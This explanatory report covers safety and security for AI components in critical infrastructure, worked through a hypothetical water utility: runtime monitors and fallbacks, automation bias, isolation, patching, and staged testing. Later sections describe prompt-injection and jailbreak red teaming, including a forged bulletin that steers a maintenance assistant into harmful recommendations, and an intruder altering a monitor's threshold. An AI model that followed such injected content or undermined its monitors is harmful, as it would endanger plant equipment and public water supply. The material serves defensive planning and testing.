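The threshold depends on accurate figures for how quickly the valve closes and how fast the water can rise. If the valve gets stiff with age and takes 40 seconds to close, switching at 4.70 m could let the water reach 5.15 m. If the utility adds pumps that double the fastest rise, even a valve in perfect condition would close too late. Neither problem would show up in the decision module's software, which would be working as designed. The utility has to time the valve regularly and recalculate the threshold whenever it changes the equipment.

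A more cautious threshold of 4.0 m would allow for a much slower valve, but it would leave the top fifth of the tank unused. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off in more complex systems. Working out the switching rule in advance keeps the calculations quick, but the rule can be too conservative if engineers know little about what the fallback can recover from. While the process is running, software can instead predict where it might go next, but this takes more computing power.

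Closing the inlet is also safe only for a while, because the town will eventually drain the tank and lose water pressure. The fallback needs a low limit as well as a high one, or a person who takes over before the tank runs low. The fallback also shouldn't return control to the scheduler as soon as the level drops, because whatever caused the problem may still be there.

#### Runtime assurance in aircraft

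Auto GCAS, a system on US F-16 fighters, uses runtime assurance to stop them from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The controller it overrides is usually a human pilot, who may have lost consciousness in a hard turn. The same approach can work for an AI because the monitor checks where the aircraft is heading, regardless of the cause.

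Verifying a fallback in advance can be hard when the process is more complicated than a tank. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced advance verification with checks during operation. Roughly, the system accepts a new command only if a safe sequence of backup commands would still be available afterwards. Otherwise it uses the last backup sequence that passed the check. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16s and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the method provably prevented collisions. The proof assumes that the mathematical model of the aircraft is accurate, much as the tank calculation assumes a 25-second valve.

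### What if the monitor shares parts with the AI?

*Certified Control* treats a monitor as trustworthy only if it is properly isolated and its check is enough to ensure safety. A utility could easily lose that isolation by skipping a second sensor to save money or by putting everything on one network.

| Shared part | How both protections can fail together |
|---|---|
| Level sensor | The sensor sticks at 4.2 m while the tank fills, so neither the scheduler nor the monitor reacts |
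| Software | A faulty update to a shared library crashes both |
| Network | An intruder who controls the scheduler also changes the monitor's threshold from 4.70 m to 5.70 m |
| Valve | The valve jams, so the monitor detects the problem but can't stop the water |

Even a small overlap can remove most of the protection. Suppose the scheduler lets the water get dangerously high once a year, and a fully separate monitor fails to respond one time in 100. The tank would overflow about once a century. Now suppose that one in ten of those dangerous events happens because of a stuck sensor that the monitor also uses. The monitor misses all of those, so the expected number of overflows a year is

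0.1 + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.109,

or about one every nine years. An attacker makes this worse by choosing the shared part deliberately.

A cheap remedy for the tank is a float switch at 4.70 m, wired directly to cut the pumps' power. The switch has no software for an intruder to change and doesn't use the scheduler's sensor. It can still stick, so someone has to test it by lifting the float and checking that the pumps stop. Changing the threshold requires a trip to the tank, which is inconvenient for the engineer but means a hacker can't change it remotely.

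#### Triton

In 2017, attackers tried to tamper with the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, and their malware, later named Triton, reached the safety controllers. The attackers had gained remote access to the computer that staff used to program those controllers. The controllers had a physical key meant to block reprogramming during normal operation, but staff had left it in the programming position.

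The attackers seem to have made a mistake. Some controllers detected a fault and shut down the process, which led to the investigation that uncovered the malware. If the changes had worked, the plant might have kept running normally with safety controllers that wouldn't respond in an emergency.

Triton didn't involve AI, but an AI-enabled attacker could carry out a similar attack more quickly. Some of the Siemens controller models that attackers targeted in 2026 perform safety functions. Operators should therefore keep safety controllers off the networks that AI components use, and keep each controller's key switch in the position that blocks changes.

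### Is human approval a reliable safeguard?

Operators are too slow to save a tank in an emergency, but they have plenty of time to decide whether to take a pump out of service next week. CISA recommends involving operators in critical decisions, partly to keep them in practice. Their approval adds protection only if they are likely to notice when the AI is wrong.

Experiments suggest that people often fail to catch an automated aid's errors, even when they have correct instruments to check it against. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some also had an automated aid that told them when to act. The gauges were always correct, but the aid sometimes missed an event. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of those events, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges.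 When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

Professionals make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced group chose the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%.

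This is consistent with the Swedish trial described earlier, in which AI-supported screening found more cancers. If an AI tool is usually right, following it can improve average results even when people catch few of its errors. But an attacker can choose when the AI is wrong, so a good average record is weak evidence of safety under attack. An operator who accepts nearly everything the AI recommends isn't an independent layer of protection.

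#### When does approval become routine?

Suppose the utility's scheduler sends an operator 200 pump changes a day for approval, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. The operator would see a dangerous change about once every five days, after approving roughly 1,000 safe ones. At 20 seconds each, the approvals would take more than an hour a day, and the operator would probably give them little thought.

Ordinary software could instead accept changes within a narrow range, such as adjusting a pump's speed by less than 5%, and send the rest to the operator. If that left four requests a day, the operator could spend ten minutes on each. The software would also need to limit the total change per day, because an attacker could otherwise make a large change in many small steps.

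The operator also needs information that didn't come from the AI, because an operator who sees only the AI's summary is mainly judging how well it is written. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. For example, someone could listen to a pump before approving its replacement.

Human approval works best for decisions that are rare, important and leave enough time to investigate. It also works better when refusing is easy, because people will approve more requests if they have to explain every refusal in writing but not their approvals. If nobody answers a request in time, the process should stay in a safe condition.

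#### Do people lose the skills they need to take over?

Some of the best evidence for the loss of skill that CISA warns about comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

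That study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload between the two periods may explain part of the drop. The result is still worrying because these doctors had used AI for only a few months.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' physical control of the aircraft held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising an instrument failure.

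If plant operators are similar, they need to practise both turning valves by hand and working out which valve to turn when some of the readings are wrong.

### Falling back to ordinary automation

If ordinary automation can take over when the AI fails, operators don't have to run the plant by hand. For example, a water utility that uses AI to schedule its pumps could keep a simple rule in the tank's PLC that starts the pumps when the level falls below 2 m and stops them at 4 m. Electricity would cost more without the AI scheduler, but the town would still have water.

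CISA says that adding AI creates new ways for the whole system to fail, and that operators should include these in their safety and incident plans. The plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. For the scheduler, they might look like this:

| Failure | How the utility detects it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's service goes down | No new schedule arrives for ten minutes | The PLC uses its fixed rule |
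| The scheduler requests an impossible pump speed | The PLC checks the request against the pump's limits | The PLC rejects it and uses its fixed rule |
| A new housing estate changes demand, so forecasts get worse | Forecast errors stay above a set limit for a week | Staff switch to the fixed rule until engineers retrain the model |
| False readings make the scheduler overfill the tank | The float switch trips at 4.70 m | The pumps lose power and staff investigate |

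The third failure is the easiest to miss because the scheduler keeps producing schedules that look reasonable. CISA advises operators to set, in advance, the performance and safety thresholds at which they will return to a system without AI. Otherwise, staff may repeatedly delay the switch by another week because the model has been useful for two years.

The old automation needs maintenance too. If the utility replaces a pump and updates only the scheduler, the PLC's fixed rule may no longer suit the equipment. Running on that rule one day a month would reveal such problems, give staff some practice, and show how much money the scheduler saves.

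### Disconnecting the plant from outside networks

If an attack is spreading, or a government warns that one is likely, an operator may need to cut its plant off from every outside network. In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate asks operators to prepare for this by making sure they can keep critical services running for three months with their vital systems isolated.

CISA adopted the initiative in May 2026. Its guidance calls for operators to plan for running safely in isolation "for weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reported. CISA says operators should assume that in a conflict, telecoms, internet and vendor connections will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to the operational technology (OT) network.

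More detailed advice followed in July, in Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026). It recommends disconnecting in stages and deciding beforehand what will trigger each one. Its example is a fictional electricity company, but the stages also suit the water utility:

1. **Block remote workers from the plant network.** The pump contractor can no longer log in from home.
2. **Block remote access from the utility's own offices.** Engineers have to go to the control room.
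3. **Cut all connections between the plant and other networks.** A scheduler in a vendor's cloud stops working, and the maintenance assistant stops receiving pump readings.
4. **Cut less important links to other operators' plants.** Staff may have to phone a neighbouring utility to arrange water transfers.
5. **Isolate the vital systems completely.** The plant runs on its own equipment and staff.

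A process that has to survive stage 3 cannot depend on cloud-based AI. A model on the plant's own servers could keep running, but it might lose weather forecasts, electricity prices and updates. The utility should therefore test in advance how well the scheduler works without them.

#### Hidden connections

Physical isolation is possible only if the plant doesn't share active equipment, such as switches and servers, with other networks. The Australian guidance also lists less obvious dependencies, including login services, clocks, backups and the system that translates computer names into network addresses. At the water utility, the control-room screens might check passwords on an office server. Disconnecting the office network in an emergency would then lock operators out.

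For this reason, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some may miss dependencies. It also tells operators to keep a paper copy of the plan. A plan stored only on the office network would disappear at stage 3.

#### What isolation can't do

Isolation can prevent an outside attacker from sending new commands, but malware already inside the plant may not need them. Industroyer 2, malware built to attack a Ukrainian substation in 2022, contained exact values for that site. A float switch on a tank still works even if an intruder is already on the plant network.

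Isolating a system also creates risks. The system misses security updates, and outside specialists can't easily see what is happening. Staff have to carry data on USB sticks, which may be infected, and the computer that checks them for malware may be out of date.

Some operators can't disconnect fully because their essential service depends on the internet or on widely scattered sites. The Australian guidance advises them to strengthen the boundary around their plant networks and be ready to rebuild vital systems quickly. Where sites must communicate over a telephone company's network, it recommends strong encryption on dedicated devices.

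Operators also need to decide how much service they must provide. The guidance suggests setting a target, such as a certain amount of water per day, based on critical customers. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told reporters that energy utilities can choose to supply one customer over another when capacity is short, but water systems aren't designed to work that way. A water utility may therefore have to reduce demand across the whole town.

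### Could the staff run the plant by hand?

If the ordinary automation fails as well, people have to run the process themselves. In a survey by the training company SANS, only 15% of respondents said their critical operations were fully capable of safe manual production for more than 48 hours without central control systems.

The figure comes from the *2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey*, which SANS published on 10 November (ICS stands for industrial control systems). *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 696 practitioners took part. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know. The survey shows that many people responsible for these systems couldn't answer a basic question about them. It doesn't show that 85% of plants would fail, because the fully capable share would be 55% if everyone who didn't know turned out to be fully capable.

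The answers are also self-assessments, and Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, notes that seven vendors sponsored the survey, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. An earlier SANS survey, from 2023, found that 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity. Having a plan is different from being able to follow it for more than two days, so the two surveys don't show that manual capability has collapsed since then.

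Two days may not be enough anyway. In 31% of the ransomware incidents in the 2026 survey, the facility or system was down for 8 to 30 days, according to Hinton. In another 11%, it was down for one to three months.

SANS also surveyed senior security executives, and every one who answered expected production to continue if their entire IT network were compromised. Of these, 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% to manage temporarily by hand. The 62% may not contradict the practitioners' answers, because "temporarily" could mean 12 hours. SANS also asked the two groups different questions and didn't say how many executives responded.

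Hinton reports that only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. Plant managers and frontline staff have to attend practice exercises at 58% of the executives' organisations, compared with 83% for the IT security team. At many organisations, therefore, the people who would have to turn the valves by hand don't have to take part in the exercises.

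Experience may also be concentrated in very few people. Zorz reports that 68% of respondents said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk. An AI assistant trained on those employees' notes might help after they retire, but not if an attack has taken it offline.

#### Slowing the process down

Manual operation may require changing the process itself. At its fastest, the water utility's tank can rise from 4.0 m to 5.0 m in 100 seconds, so a person who needs 120 seconds to respond can't control it safely. If staff cut the maximum inflow to a tenth, the level would rise at most 0.12 m in those 120 seconds, and the person could safely start to respond at 4.83 m, allowing for the sensor error.

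But at a tenth of the inflow, the town may use water faster than the pumps can replace it. The utility would have to calculate how long the tank would last and how much to reduce demand.

The utility also needs enough people to run the process manually. Keeping one operator on duty around the clock in a central control room takes 168 hours of work a week, or just over four full-time jobs. If manual operation needs one person at each of five sites, it takes 840 hours a week, or 21 full-time jobs. A utility that has used AI to justify a smaller operations team may no longer have 21 people who know how to do the work. It should count the cost of keeping and training them when it first decides whether the AI is worth adding.

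## How quickly must operators patch and contain attacks?

An exposure window starts when someone develops a working exploit, a way to take advantage of a flaw, and ends when the operator installs a fix. AI can lengthen the window by helping attackers develop exploits sooner. Faster patching shortens it, but many plants and hospitals can't patch much faster than they do now.

### How long are exposure windows?

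In 2018, attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch came out. The average fell to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means that exploitation began before the patch came out. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* reports the same estimate and describes exploitation before a patch as routine.

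Operators can still have time to patch before most attacks, even when the average is −7 days. That would be the average if attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits. But the 2025 estimate predates ARTEX and the surge in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026.

Fixes take much longer. Verizon's 2026 data breach report put the median time to fully resolve a flaw at 43 days, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited flaws, down from 38% the year before. Tenable sells software for finding and ranking flaws, but these are Verizon's figures.

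Neither figure is specific to operational technology (OT), where how long a patch waits often depends on when the plant can shut down. If a plant installs updates only during an annual shutdown, a patch released on a random day waits six months on average. With four evenly spaced shutdowns a year, the average wait is about a month and a half.

### Why do plants and hospitals patch slowly?

Updating a controller usually means restarting it, and some processes take days to stop and start safely. A patch can also change how quickly a controller responds or stop it from communicating with older equipment. Engineers therefore want to test the patch first, which is hard without a spare controller.

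The operator may also need the supplier's agreement to install a patch. Suppliers often support their control software only on particular versions of Windows, so a utility that installs a Windows update early may lose that support when it most needs help. Old equipment may have no patch.

Hospitals have similar problems patching scanners, ventilators and infusion pumps. The manufacturer normally has to test a patch before the hospital can install it, and the device may be in use on a patient. Updating 300 infusion pumps at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, not counting the time to find them.

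Safety certification adds another delay. A certificate for a safety controller usually applies to a particular version of its software, so the manufacturer may need to repeat some tests after a change. Retesting is often sensible, because a faulty patch on a ventilator could do more harm than the flaw it was meant to fix.

### What if AI removes the warning time?

Suppose that attackers used to need two days after a patch came out to develop an exploit, and AI cuts this to none. For each flaw,

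exposed days = days to install the patch − days to develop the exploit.

| Network | Time to patch | Exposed days before AI | Exposed days with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 3 days | 1 | 3 | 200% |
| Plant | 90 days | 88 | 90 | 2% |

The office loses most of the benefit of patching quickly. AI makes little difference to how long the plant is exposed, because it was already exposed for nearly the whole period. Even if its engineers work hard and patch in 80 days, the plant is exposed for all 80, whereas taking the vulnerable controller off the internet on the first day would limit direct access by outsiders to one day. The plant gains more from removing exposure and adding compensating controls than from patching slightly faster.

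If the exploit appears seven days before the patch, which was the average in 2025, the office is exposed for 10 days and the plant for 97. Even an office that patches immediately is exposed for seven days.

The example leaves out the number of flaws. Total exposed days across all flaws would rise from 100 to 300 for an office with 100 flaws a year, and from 176 to 180 for a plant with two. The office would then have more total exposure than the plant.

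The example also leaves out the number of attackers. If AI raises attempts from one a day to three, the plant faces 270 attempts on each flaw instead of 88, and the 2% increase in its exposure window badly understates the change in risk. The example doesn't count damage either, though a day's exposure on a safety controller is clearly worse than one on an office printer.

### What can an operator do while it waits for a patch?

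If an organisation can't patch immediately, CISA recommends that it consider removing the device or adding compensating controls. The hypothetical water utility might have a flawed controller that it can't patch until a shutdown in 90 days. It could add most of these controls within a day:

| Control | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Unplug the contractor's modem | Direct attacks from the internet | Attacks from inside the utility's network |
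| Let only one engineering computer connect to the controller | Attacks from other computers | Attacks through the engineering computer |
| Turn the controller's key switch to the position that blocks reprogramming | Remote changes to the program | On some models, changes to values such as the level at which a pump stops |
| Raise an alarm on any unscheduled change | Nothing directly, but staff find out sooner | Damage before anyone responds |

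These controls can stop working without anyone noticing. A contractor may plug the modem back in, or an engineer may allow a second computer to connect and forget to revoke its access. The utility should assign someone to check the controls every week until it installs the patch.

### Which flaws should operators fix first?

Most organisations have more flaws than they can fix at once. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive issued on 10 June, ranks them with four questions:

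1. Is the device exposed to a public network such as the internet?
2. Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue?
3. Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
4. Does exploiting it give the attacker total or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every flaw in the standard public list. The organisation has to answer only the question about exposure, but the water utility would get that one wrong because it doesn't know about the modem.

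The deadlines below come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

| Flaw and device | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
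| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, plus check for intruders |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days, plus check for intruders | 3 days | 3 days, plus check for intruders |

The check for intruders is there because a patch doesn't remove someone who broke in before it was installed.

Taking a device off public networks can extend the deadline. For an automatable flaw that gives total control but isn't in the catalogue, the deadline goes from 3 days to 60. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline stays at 3 days, presumably because an intruder elsewhere on the network could still use it.

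The short deadlines apply to relatively few flaws. Tenable reported that in an early analysis at one large agency, CISA found that 1% of cases fell into the three-day category and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The previous directive gave agencies 14 days to fix every recent flaw in the catalogue, whatever the device.

#### Who has to follow the directive?

The directive binds federal civilian agencies, which have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines. It doesn't cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. Contractors must comply only if their contracts require it. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services, is making matching rules mandatory by the same date.

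In October, CISA gave agencies only days to fix critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used for websites, because attackers were already exploiting the flaws, according to Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026).

The directive doesn't bind the water utility, though CISA (2026) says its approach could help any organisation. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may mistake them for a schedule everyone should follow. It also points out that the guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch or that attackers exploit before CISA adds them to the catalogue.

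Both gaps matter in OT. The utility could still use the four questions to rank its flaws, but put a compensating control in place within three days and install the patch at the next safe opportunity.

### How quickly can an operator contain an intruder?

Containment means stopping an intruder from spreading or doing further harm. Someone has to detect the intrusion, decide what to do and isolate the affected machines. Some intruders gain privileged access within three hours, as described earlier. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found attackers passing access to another group in 22 seconds, according to Help Net Security. That leaves operators little time to treat a break-in as minor, though the new group may need longer than 22 seconds to do serious damage.

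Deciding whether to disconnect a system can easily take longer than the rest of the containment work. For example, if an intruder enters a water utility's business network at night, the person on duty may have to reach a manager before disconnecting anything.

| Stage | Manager decides | Manager decides, with a faster detector | Person on duty has advance approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 20 minutes |
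| Decision | 180 minutes | 180 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Isolation | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 210 minutes | 191 minutes | 35 minutes |

In this invented case, buying a faster AI detector saves 19 minutes but still leaves the utility too slow to contain a three-hour attack. Approving containment in advance saves almost three hours and costs very little. CISA's alert on agentic offensive frameworks recommends naming people who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) also highlights advance authorisation.

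#### Automatic, pre-approved or case by case?

All three approaches can harm a running plant.

| Approach | Main advantage | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic: software acts on an alarm | Takes seconds | A false alarm disconnects the control-room screens, so operators can't see the tank level |
| Pre-approved: a named person acts under agreed conditions | Takes minutes, and a person can check the situation | The plan assumes a backup pump is available, but it is out for repair |
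| Case by case: managers discuss each response | Can take unusual conditions into account | The intruder changes pump settings while the managers are still talking |

Automatic containment suits an office laptop. Pre-approval suits cutting the link between the business and plant networks, which stops an intruder from crossing over while the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) keep running the pumps. Someone who understands the current state of the process should usually decide whether to stop it, but the independent safety system should still act automatically.

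A pre-approved plan should say who may act and under what conditions. At the water utility, the plan might let the night operator unplug the link after an unexplained login to the jump host, provided that the control-room screens work without the link. It should also say how to reconnect the link and who can approve that. Operators need to know that they won't be punished for a reasonable false alarm, or they will probably still call the manager before acting.

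#### Keeping the evidence

Acting quickly can destroy evidence. Restarting a computer erases its memory, which may hold the only trace of how the intruder got in. The guidance accompanying BOD 26-04 therefore tells agencies to collect this evidence before applying critical patches, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. It sets out these steps for the most urgent flaws, counting from when CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue:

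- **Within 2 hours:** work out which systems could be affected, and set up a way to communicate that doesn't rely on them.
- **2 to 24 hours:** save evidence, then patch.
- **6 to 24 hours:** begin containment.
- **24 to 48 hours:** look for signs of an intruder.
- **48 to 72 hours:** report the findings and recommend what to do next.

This timetable is for investigating a possible intrusion, but it is too slow for one that staff can see happening. An intruder who needs three hours could finish before containment begins. In a plant, unplugging a computer's network cable is often a good compromise because it cuts off the intruder without erasing the computer's memory.

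### Why does long-lived equipment need replaceable cryptography?

Some flaws are in the cryptography that protects equipment. A controller may use it to encrypt remote connections and check the digital signature on an update. If the algorithm is fixed in the hardware, a patch can't replace it, and the exposure window lasts until the operator replaces the controller.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, working independently, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that help keep internet traffic secure. Both made the discovery during tests of models they hadn't released. The flaws are mathematical, so even a perfectly programmed product could have them. The companies reported them to the US government and say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public.

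The companies also say the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which specify newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers and based on different mathematics. Their statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. An operator therefore can't use the statement to work out whether a particular controller is vulnerable.

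Three days earlier, the NSA had advised operators of US national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British officials confirmed that the discovery concerns cryptography now in use, but they too saw no immediate threat.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new quantum-resistant encryption standards by the first half of 2027. A water utility can't move that quickly if its controllers need new hardware. A controller it buys in 2027 might still be running in 2047, and NSA warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*. Nozomi Networks' *NSA Says Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography Now* likewise treats the long lifetimes of operational technology as a planning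 problem.

#### Replacing it more than once

Switching to a post-quantum algorithm once may not be enough. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack didn't affect any working systems, but if a manufacturer had built HAWK permanently into a controller, its customers would have had to replace the hardware.

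NSA is urging operators to build "crypto-agility", according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. This means being able to change algorithms without replacing the whole system. Before buying a controller, the utility could ask the manufacturer:

- Can an update replace every algorithm, including the one that checks updates?
- Does the controller have enough memory and processing power for larger keys and signatures?
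- How long will the manufacturer keep providing updates?

A utility's controller uses its old signature algorithm to check the update that installs the new one. If attackers can already forge the old signatures, the controller will accept a false update from them. The utility needs to switch algorithms before attackers can do this, or have an engineer install the update in person from a trusted copy.

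Post-quantum signatures can be too large for equipment that otherwise seems easy to update. A common signature in use today takes 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, takes 2,420. On an old radio link that carries 960 bytes a second, sending the signature would take about 2.5 seconds instead of less than a tenth of a second. That delay is harmless for a monthly update but could be a serious problem if a utility signs every command to a pump.

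The utility could put a replaceable gateway in front of controllers it can't upgrade, to encrypt their outside connections with newer algorithms. The network between the gateway and the controllers would keep the old cryptography, so it would still need physical protection.

A gateway also can't protect data that somebody has already copied. NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now, hoping to read it later, so the utility should start with the connections that carry network diagrams and other long-lived engineering data.

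## How can operators test an AI-enabled system before relying on it?

The protections around an AI component depend on assumptions, such as that a valve will close in 25 seconds or that a technician will notice bad advice. The hypothetical water utility can check these assumptions in stages, starting with tests that can't affect the water supply and moving closer to the real pumps only when the AI passes.

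### From recorded data to live readings

CISA advises operators to start on equipment set aside for testing, where simple tests let them try many versions quickly. Later tests should be more realistic and include "hardware in the loop", which connects real devices to a simulated process. The AI should go into the working plant only after these tests, and operators should test it further there.

CISA's advice doesn't put a number on how much testing is enough. The utility should therefore write down what would stop the project before it starts, because people who have worked on something for a year tend to find excuses for a bad result. For the scheduler that fills the storage tank, the stages might look like this:

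| Stage | What it can reveal | What would stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data: the scheduler plans pumping for past days | Poor forecasts and gaps in the data | It would save no more money than the fixed rule in the PLC |
| Simulation: it runs a computer model of the tank | Unsafe schedules during a burst main, a sensor fault or an attack | The simulated water passes 5.0 m even with the fallback working |
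| Test bench: a real PLC, valve and float switch respond to the simulated tank | Slow equipment, incompatible messages and bad restarts after a power cut | The valve takes 40 seconds to close, or the float switch doesn't cut the power |
| Shadow operation: it receives live readings while the fixed rule runs the pumps | Faulty sensors, unusual demand and too many false alarms | It requests an unsafe change that engineers can't explain |

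Recorded data is easy to use but contains few emergencies. The utility should also test on months that the model didn't train on. Otherwise, the scheduler may do well only because the model trained on the test data.

A simulator can run a thousand emergencies overnight, but it repeats its designers' mistakes. If they assumed that the valve closes in 25 seconds, the simulated valve always will, even if the real one doesn't. Testing the real valve on the test bench can expose that error. CISA notes that virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects don't matter, so the utility could use them to check message formats and keep the real valve for timing tests.

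A small utility may not be able to afford a test bench. CISA suggests asking the vendor what it has tested, including whether it used the same operating system versions and communication protocols as the utility. A vendor's test on a newer PLC is weak evidence of how the system will work with a 15-year-old one at a pumping station.

Shadow operation also can't show how the scheduler handles the consequences of its own decisions, because the fixed rule still controls the tank. For example, the scheduler might have left the tank low at 6 pm, but the fixed rule has already filled it. Engineers have to estimate how the scheduler's decisions would have changed the tank's level, then give the scheduler control of one tank while the float switch and the fallback stay in place.

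Showing that dangerous errors are rare also takes a long time. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below 3/*n* with about 95% confidence. Suppose the scheduler requests 200 pump changes a day and none of the 18,000 requests over 90 days is dangerous. The rate of dangerous requests is then probably below one in 6,000, but one in 6,000 would still mean about one dangerous request a month. The calculation also holds only if future conditions resemble those 90 days, which they won't if the trial ends before summer or an attacker gets involved.

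### Why is average accuracy the wrong measure against an attacker?

An average gives each situation a weight according to how often it normally occurs. An attacker looks for the worst situation and then makes it occur. If *p*(*x*) is the normal frequency of an input *x* and *L*(*x*) is the damage the AI's response to it would cause,

average damage = the sum of *p*(*x*) × *L*(*x*) over all inputs,

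damage under attack = the largest *L*(*x*) among inputs the attacker can create.

The second line doesn't contain *p*(*x*), so a dangerous input gets no safer by being rare.

Suppose the utility is choosing between two maintenance assistants. Assistant A gives wrong answers to 1% of ordinary questions and assistant B to 4%. A wrong answer usually costs $100, so errors cost an average of $1 per question with A and $4 with B. But one strange document, which would turn up by chance once in a million questions, makes A recommend a setting that destroys a $40,000 pump. This adds four cents to A's average cost per question. Assistant B has a separate check that rejects settings outside the manufacturer's limits, so its worst error costs $500. A is the better choice if the document only turns up by chance, but B is better if someone finds the document and sends it to the utility.

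A low attack success rate is also misleading when attackers can try repeatedly. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attackers can do better by learning from each failure, as in the adaptive attacks described earlier.

A more useful test result would state the worst outcome found, what access the testers had and how long they tried. For example, a result could read, "In 40 hours, testers who could send documents but couldn't edit the equipment database caused one order for the wrong bearing."

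### Red teaming the whole system

In red teaming, people or software attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A red team that tests only the language model may miss the weaknesses that matter most, because harm also depends on the documents the model reads, its permissions, the software that checks its output and the people who act on its advice. At the water utility, the team could send a forged bulletin to a copy of the assistant and see whether a technician approves the resulting work order. The test should stop there, before anyone touches a working pump.

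AI can do some of this work. The 16 Google DeepMind agents described earlier red-teamed the company's own models, but they concentrated on prompt injection. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader method from the Chinese technology company Tencent. The company's free software, AI-Infra-Guard, divides an agent's weak points into four layers and tests each in a different way.

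| Layer | How AI-Infra-Guard tests it | What it might find at the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Fixed rules compare software with known flaws | The server that runs the model needs no password |
| Tools and protocols | A language model reads the code and descriptions of the agent's tools | The document-search tool can also run commands |
| Agent behaviour | A language model talks to the agent over several turns | The assistant reveals a supplier's password |
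| Model | Software tries many kinds of jailbreak, and another model judges the replies | The model gives dangerous instructions when the request is in code |

Fixed rules suit the first layer because they are fast and give the same result every time. They can't determine whether an agent has been too helpful to a stranger, so the third layer tests the agent through conversation. In that layer, the software uses harmless made-up secrets called "canary tokens". If one appears in the agent's reply, the agent has leaked information, so testers don't need another model to judge the reply.

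The red-teaming software is itself vulnerable to prompt injection, since it reads code and text that an attacker may have written. Yang and colleagues therefore make it treat everything it examines as untrusted.

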